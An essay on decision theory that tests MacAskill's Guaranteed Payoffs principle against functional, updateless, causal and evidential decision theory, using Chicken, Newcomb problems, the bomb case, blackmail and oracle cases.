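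Suppose it has never occurred to Alice that a driver might be crazy. She adopts the policy of going straight, expecting the other driver to swerve, and thinks of crazy drivers only after the other driver goes straight. She crashes if she is closed-minded, but if she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy drivers from the start. If the answer is one-half, she swerves, as Guaranteed Payoffs requires. If it is 5 percent, her original policy is still worth 0.45 under the revised prior, so she goes straight and crashes.

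Other agents can exploit open-mindedness. If an ordinary driver knows that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers, that driver can go straight on purpose to make her think of them. Alice then gets −1 against a driver who would have swerved if she were closed-minded. *Open-minded updatelessness* claims that no policy can always be both immune to this kind of exploitation and best by the revised prior. It favors the policy that is best by the revised prior, even though others can sometimes exploit it.

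One commenter on the essay thought that Alice gives up value by being able to revoke a commitment, because the point of committing in Chicken is to make the other driver back down. The reply was that she loses nothing by the prior she now endorses, since she would have chosen to swerve if she had known about crazy drivers from the beginning. Another commenter argued that agents could still compete to influence one another's revised priors by behaving in crazy ways. The reply was that others can profit only by making Alice aware of things she would have wanted to take into account anyway. The same commenter also doubted that people can cleanly separate what they have learned from the world from what they have worked out by thinking, as they must to reconstruct a prior.

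An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't have to reconstruct a prior. When she sees the other driver go straight, she swerves, whether or not she has ever imagined a crazy driver. She never crashes, but every ordinary driver who can predict her will go straight, so she gets −1 against each of them.

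## Does the principle assume what it is meant to test?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill presents Guaranteed Payoffs as a constraint on any plausible decision theory. Such a test should not presuppose one of the theories it judges. But to apply the principle, we need to know what each act would bring about, how certain the agent is of that outcome, and how much she wants it. Defenders of UDT and FDT can question the principle on each point.

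### What would the act bring?

The causal argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem varies the agent's act while holding the prediction fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to watching a working calculator add 6288 and 1048 and imagining that it displays 3159, although the sum is still 7336. Since the prediction depends on the agent's decision function, they think anyone who imagines a different act should also imagine a different prediction.

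Yudkowsky and Soares define a version of dominance that fits their own decision theory. In this sense, one act dominates another if switching the output of the agent's algorithm to it, and changing everything that depends on that output, is sometimes better and never worse. An evidential decision theorist could define the dominant act as the one with the higher expected utility given that she performs it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance is not a neutral way to choose between theories, since each theory has its own version.

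That conclusion is premature. The evidential version compares averages, while dominance is supposed to compare acts state by state, so it is just evidential decision theory under another name. The functional version does compare acts state by state, but it supports taking one box only if the predictor is perfect.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
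| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the predictor can err, neither act dominates, and the case for taking one box depends on how likely an error is. Yudkowsky and Soares are still right that causal dominance depends on what one holds fixed, which raises the question of whether Guaranteed Payoffs does too.

A functional version of the principle would require an agent who is certain of the result of each output of her decision function to choose the output with the best result. Suppose the predictor in the bomb case cannot err. If the agent's function outputs "Left", the box is empty and she pays nothing, and if it outputs "Right", she pays $100. The functional principle therefore requires Left. If the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, the output "Left" could lead to either an empty box or death, so the functional principle does not apply. A functional decision theorist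 can never violate this principle, because once she is certain of the result of each output, the output's expected utility is the utility of that result.

To claim that she satisfies Guaranteed Payoffs after all, she would have to say, while looking at the bomb, that taking Left would save her $100. Schwarz argues that English does not work this way. In his example, a transparent Newcomb problem, the right-hand box is empty. It is a normal box and nothing the agent does will affect its contents, so if she were to take it alone, she would get an empty box. Whether people who take one box usually get rich does not affect the truth of that conditional.

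Schwarz allows another, "backtracking" reading, which he credits to Terry Horgan. On it, we reason from the act back to the prediction: if she were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so she would find a million. But the ordinary reading is still available, and it is much more natural if the predictor is not very reliable. Schwarz adds that if Yudkowsky and Soares really mean to describe what would happen if the agent performed each act, their theory is a special case of causal decision theory as several of its founders conceived it. They would disagree with other causal theorists only about which conditionals are true.

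Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal decision theorists imagine impossible things too. Suppose a perfect predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and gets $1,000. He thinks that if he had taken only the opaque box, he would have left with nothing, so he is imagining that a perfect predictor made a mistake. A functional decision theorist instead imagines that she would have seen something different.

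Schwarz does not accept that the two suppositions are comparable. When causal decision theorists imagine taking one box, they imagine that their decision function outputs "one box", which is mathematically possible. If the predictor is fallible, as in the bomb case, a wrong prediction is possible too. But Yudkowsky and Soares ask the agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. Schwarz doubts that her credences would then even obey the laws of probability, since she would stay certain of elementary arithmetic while denying something that follows from it. He suggests that she could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes Left, which is an ordinary possibility. This would remove the impossibility but not the conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs, because she would still be imagining an empty box while looking at a bomb.

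The argument about English matters less than it may seem, because MacAskill's principle applies when the agent is certain of the state. To avoid violating it, a functional decision theorist has to deny that the bomb's presence is part of the state. She could define a state as something that doesn't depend on her decision function. Whether the predictor was right would then be part of the state, and she would not know that until she had decided. She would therefore be choosing under uncertainty, even though she knows that Left contains a working bomb. But the principle would then no longer apply in the cases where the theories disagree, so she would do better to admit that she rejects it.

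### A principle that does not depend on the choice of conditionals

The 2026 essay *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* defends FDT by making that admission. It states a principle called Causal/Evidential Dominance, which applies only when the causal and evidential ways of supposing an act agree. Suppose that

P(x | A) = P(x | do(A)) = 1 and P(y | B) = P(y | do(B)) = 1,

so that act A is certain to lead to outcome x, and B to y, on both readings. If y is better than x, the agent should prefer B. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the two readings give different outcomes, so the principle is silent. In the bomb case both readings make death certain if she takes Left, so a functional decision theorist has to reject the principle. It is close to Guaranteed Payoffs, and it favors neither of the two standard theories.

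The essay argues for rejecting the principle because it conflicts with other attractive ones. One, which the essay calls the Guarantee Principle, is Spencer's principle that an agent should prefer a decision that guarantees her something good to one that forces something worse on her. Another, Statewise Dominance, is the sure-thing principle restricted to states that the agent's choice does not affect. The essay also assumes that preferences are transitive, and that for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

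The conflict appears in a gruesome version of Spencer's Two Rooms. If the agent enters Room 1, she burns to death. Room 2 has three boxes, and Box 3 always contains a cookie. One of the other two brings many years of bliss, and the other brings a year of torment followed by death, a fate worse than burning to death. The bliss is long enough that she would prefer an even chance of bliss or torment to a cookie. If the predictor foresees that she will take Box 1 or Box 2, the torment goes in that box. If the predictor foresees that she will take Box 3, a coin toss determines which of the other two boxes gets the torment.

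1. By the agent's own credences, Box 1 or Box 2 has at least an even chance of containing the bliss, so she prefers that box to the cookie.
2. She will therefore take Box 1 or Box 2, and if the predictor is accurate enough, she will almost certainly get the torment.
3. Burning to death is better than near-certain torment, so she enters Room 1, although she could have walked into Room 2 and taken the cookie.

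A causal decision theorist burns to death every time she faces this choice, whereas a functional decision theorist almost never burns to death in the bomb case. Causal decision theory violates the Guarantee Principle, evidential decision theory violates Statewise Dominance, and functional decision theory violates Causal/Evidential Dominance.

The essay derives the first step from Statewise Dominance, but the derivation also needs Causal/Evidential Dominance. Statewise Dominance starts from what the agent would prefer if she learned where the bliss was, and Causal/Evidential Dominance implies that she would then prefer the box that contains it. Guaranteed Payoffs and the sure-thing principle combine in the same way to imply dominance, which explains how FDT can avoid the conflict by rejecting only one of them.

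To show a drawback of evidential decision theory's escape, the essay describes a predictor who emails people only if they have termites or would pay $1,000 on getting the email. Before the email, the agent thought it 50 percent likely that she had termites, which would cost her $100,000. If she refuses to pay, she can be almost certain that she has them, so refusing is worth about −$100,000. If she pays, the email gives her no evidence about termites, so paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100,000) − $1,000 = −$51,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether she has termites.

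Someone might try to avoid these results by resolving in advance to take the cookie or ignore the email. The essay replies that the same kind of resolution would also support leaving the $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb problem, which Causal/Evidential Dominance forbids. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to defend one of the standard theories by appealing to resoluteness while also using Guaranteed Payoffs to condemn FDT.

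If the essay is right, each of these theories violates some principle that looks hard to deny, so violating Guaranteed Payoffs cannot by itself refute FDT. But the violations need not be equally serious. The Guarantee Principle concerns an agent who has to plan around her own later choices, while Guaranteed Payoffs concerns a single choice whose results she already knows. A causal decision theorist can reasonably be more confident of Guaranteed Payoffs.

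### How certain must the agent be?

Many philosophers think that nobody should have credence 1 in an empirical claim. An agent with credence 1 that the bomb is real would stake her life on it to win a cent. She also couldn't change her mind by conditioning on new evidence, since her credence would stay at 1 whatever she learned. If the bomb later looked like cardboard, she would have to conclude that she was misperceiving it.

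MacAskill anticipates this objection and gives two replies. The first is that an agent has credence 1 in any proposition that is part of her evidence. How often the principle applies then depends on what counts as evidence. The agent is certain that there is a bomb in Left if that is part of her evidence, but not if her evidence is only that she seems to see one. Even on the stricter view, we can ask what a theory would recommend to an agent who was certain. The objection shows that the principle may seldom apply to real people, but it could still be true.

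MacAskill's other reply is that similar principles could rely on "approximations to certainty". He does not formulate one, and the obvious attempt fails. Suppose the agent is almost certain that act a is better than act b by d, but gives a credence of ε to a state in which a is worse by M. If the state does not depend on her act, a has the higher expected utility only if

(1 − ε) × d > ε × M.

Let d be $100, ε one in a million and M $1 billion. The left side is just under $100 and the right side is $1,000, so she should choose b, although she is 99.9999 percent sure that it will leave her $100 worse off. People make choices like this whenever they buy insurance against an unlikely disaster. No fixed level of near-certainty avoids the problem, because for any ε above zero, she should choose b if M is large enough.

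The principle therefore needs a limit on the stakes. In this example, a is better only if M is below $99,999,900. If ε were one in 100, M would have to be below $9,900. The bomb case is well within the limit, since Right has the higher expected utility as long as the agent's credence in a working bomb is above one in 10,000.

This version still assumes that her credence in the state is the same whichever act she considers, which an evidential decision theorist may deny. A version that both standard theories satisfy requires her to be nearly certain of the state given each act. Let ε now be the most credence she gives to other states, on the supposition of either act. Let S be the most by which either act's payoff could differ from what it would be in the expected state. Doubts about the state can then lower the value of a by at most ε × S and raise the value of b by at most ε × S. So a is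 better on either theory if

d > 2 × ε × S.

With the earlier utilities for the bomb case, d is 999,900 and S is 1,000,000, so it is enough for her to be 51 percent sure of the bomb given either act. A functional decision theorist who meets this condition will still take Left, so MacAskill's objection does not require perfect certainty.

But the new version is harder to defend as a constraint on every theory. MacAskill supported the original by arguing that an agent who knows the outcome of each act does not need expected utility theory. The near-certain version depends on how much better each outcome is and on how to weigh a likely gain against an unlikely loss. Someone who always tries to avoid the worst possible outcome will refuse $100 if it comes with a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,000. She satisfies Guaranteed Payoffs and violates both near-certain versions. She may be too cautious,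 but she does not knowingly choose the worse outcome.

### When the agent knows the future

Demski objected that full certainty would include certainty about one's own act. This raises the question of whether the principle can apply to an agent who already knows what she will do. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow discusses an agent who can take either a guaranteed $1 or a guaranteed $100. An oracle who can see the future tells her that she will take the $1. Gallow thinks she should take the $100, because the prophecy doesn't change what she wants or what she would get from each choice.

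If she takes the $1, she may have known that she would, but knowing it does not make it inevitable. Gallow compares her to someone who knows he will sleep through an important meeting and tells himself that he has no reason to get up, since he will miss it anyway. If he got up, he would no longer know that he was going to miss it. Likewise, as the agent sees herself reaching for the $100, she should begin to doubt the prophecy or her memory of it.

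An agent with credence 1 in the prophecy could not come to doubt it by updating, so Demski's point applies to an agent who is certain of everything. But Guaranteed Payoffs requires an agent to be certain only of the state and the payoffs. She can be certain that one bill is worth $100 and still doubt what the oracle said about her choice.

Now suppose the oracle tells her only that she will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If that were a state, she would be $100 richer whichever bill she took, and the principle would let her take the $1. Gallow raises this problem for a theory of Reuben Stern's, on which agents hold their foreknowledge fixed while they compare acts. Guaranteed Payoffs avoids the problem only by relying on a causal idea, that a state is something the agent's act does not cause. Taking the $100 would make her $100 richer, so her being $100 richer is not a state.

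Although the principle relies on causation, some versions of causal decision theory can violate it. In another of Gallow's cases, an agent can bet on a fair coin toss. She wins $100 if the coin lands heads and loses $50 if it lands tails, and the oracle tells her that it will land tails. She knows how the coin will land and her bet has no effect on it, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to refuse. But some causal decision theorists, including David Lewis, use objective chances to work out what an act would bring. If the chance of heads is still one-half, then on their view betting is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × (−$50) = $25, and she should take a bet that she knows she will lose.

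The earlier proof that causal decision theory satisfies the principle weights states by the agent's credences, so it does not cover this version. Gallow would amend the theory so that an agent who imagines choosing differently holds fixed everything that does not causally depend on her choice, including how the coin lands. Betting is then worth −$50. Spencer would instead say that the chance of heads is no longer one-half once the agent has this foreknowledge. Both treat refusing as the right answer and adjust their theories to fit, so the principle can also count against a form of causal decision theory.

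A third case is less comfortable for evidential decision theorists who accept the principle. The agent must flip one of two coins. The black coin has a two-thirds chance of heads, and flipping it wins her $90 on heads and loses her $90 on tails. The white coin has a two-thirds chance of tails, and she neither wins nor loses money if she flips it. The oracle tells her that the coin she flips will land tails. She can then be certain that she will lose $90 if she flips the black coin and nothing if she flips the white one, so an evidential decision theorist flips the white coin.

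For a causal decision theorist, the answer depends on p, her credence that she will flip the black coin. If she does flip it, she loses $90. If she flips the white one, the prophecy was about that coin, and flipping the black one instead would have been worth ⅔ × $90 − ⅓ × $90 = $30 on average. The value of flipping the black coin is therefore

p × (−$90) + (1 − p) × $30 = $30 − $120p,

and she should flip it if p is below 25 percent. Gallow regards this sensitivity to the agent's own predictions as a problem for the theory, but thinks the theory is right about what each act would achieve. The agent knows that the coin will land tails, but not that it will land tails whatever she does.

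Guaranteed Payoffs does not apply here, because the agent's choice helps to determine which coin the prophecy is about. If the principle applied whenever the agent was certain of each act's outcome, causal decision theory would violate it here and in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. An evidential decision theorist can fairly complain that the definition of a state protects causal decision theory from this objection. The complaint is less useful to a functional decision theorist, because the agent who sees the bomb is certain of the state and of both outcomes.

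### What counts as a payoff?

The principle ranks acts by utility, so its verdict also depends on whose good the agent's utility measures. A commenter on MacAskill's essay, apparently Wei Dai, who devised UDT, pointed out that the theory cannot represent a purely self-regarding agent. In UDT, utility is a function U(E) of a whole history E. A self-regarding agent needs a function U(E, i), where i marks which person in the history she is. If a history contains a real agent who burns and a simulation of her that merely stops, she cares about the burning only if she is the real agent, but U(E) is the same in both cases.

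UDT therefore forces an agent to care about her copies. The commenter concludes that a version of the bomb argument "actually works", at least against applying UDT to people, because people plausibly have self-regarding values. The commenter sees no such problem for AI systems, since there seems to be no reason to build these values into them. Another commenter suggests that someone who had seen the bomb could keep UDT and take Right by adopting a utility function that counts only the copies in her position. The reply is that she would then be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and might want to think for a long time before committing to it.

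This may explain part of the intuition against taking Left, but it cannot explain all of the disagreement. If the predictor examines the agent's brain without creating a copy of her, there is nobody else whose interests she could neglect. She would rather lose $100 than burn to death whether or not she cares about copies, yet an updateless agent still takes Left.

Schwarz proposes keeping causal decision theory and changing what agents care about to get some of FDT's benefits. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, a woman and her clone each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish prisoner does better by confessing, whatever her clone does. A prisoner who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own will want to minimize their total years in prison.

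| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 2 | 10 |
| She confesses | 10 | 10 |

Schwarz calls silence the dominant option for an unselfish prisoner, although silence only ties with confessing if her clone confesses. If she knows that her clone has stayed silent, Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to stay silent too. It would require her to confess if she were selfish.

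Pride can do the same for victims of blackmail, like Schwarz's man who would rather be ruined than give in. In a case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has started a program that will publish damaging information and cost the victim $1,000,000 unless she pays $1,000. If she values not giving in at more than $999,000, refusing is her best act and the principle requires it. A blackmailer who can predict this will usually leave her alone, so she is as well protected as a functional decision theorist.

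The two women differ, however, in that the functional decision theorist refuses only if the blackmailer's predictions are accurate enough. If the blackmailer wrongly targets 0.09 percent of the people who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs her 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, less than the $1,000 she would lose by paying. At an error rate above 0.1 percent, she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011 percent as a rate at which she would pay, presumably meaning 0.11 percent.) The proud woman refuses even a blackmailer who chooses victims at random, and she loses $1,000,000 when the blackmailer carries out the threat.

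Changing an agent's preferences also does not reproduce everything FDT recommends. Schwarz says that the caring agent he would build would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, transparent or not, which he accepts because such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. An agent could leave the $1,000 behind without violating the principle if avoiding taking it were worth more than $1,000 to her. To take Left, she would likewise have to prefer burning to death to paying $100, and nobody would want to give an agent that preference just to save the fee.

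If enough pride can make refusing blackmail comply with the principle, then in a sense the right utilities can make any behavior comply. For any pattern of choices under certainty, we can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent chooses in each state and 0 to whatever she rejects. She will then never violate Guaranteed Payoffs. For example, we could describe the agent who takes Left as preferring "burning to death while keeping to my policy" to "paying $100 after abandoning it". If outcomes may include facts such as whether she kept to her policy, no behavior can violate the principle.

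We can check whether such a description is true by looking at behavior in other situations. A woman who values defying blackmailers will defy one who cannot predict her, even if nobody will ever blackmail her again, while a functional decision theorist without pride will pay. If a bomb got into the left-hand box by accident and nobody had predicted her choice, the functional decision theorist would take Right and pay the $100, and she would not regard this as sacrificing something worth more than her life.

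The principle also remains a real test of decision theories, because they take an agent's utilities as given. We can fix the utilities first and then ask what each theory recommends. Functional decision theorists do this in their own argument for Left. They give burning to death a very low utility and point out that agents who would take Left almost never burn. If the agent valued her policy so much that she preferred burning to paying, causal decision theorists would recommend Left too, and the predictor would make no difference. A functional decision theorist cannot count burning as a disaster when she calculates the best policy and as the better outcome when she has to carry it out.
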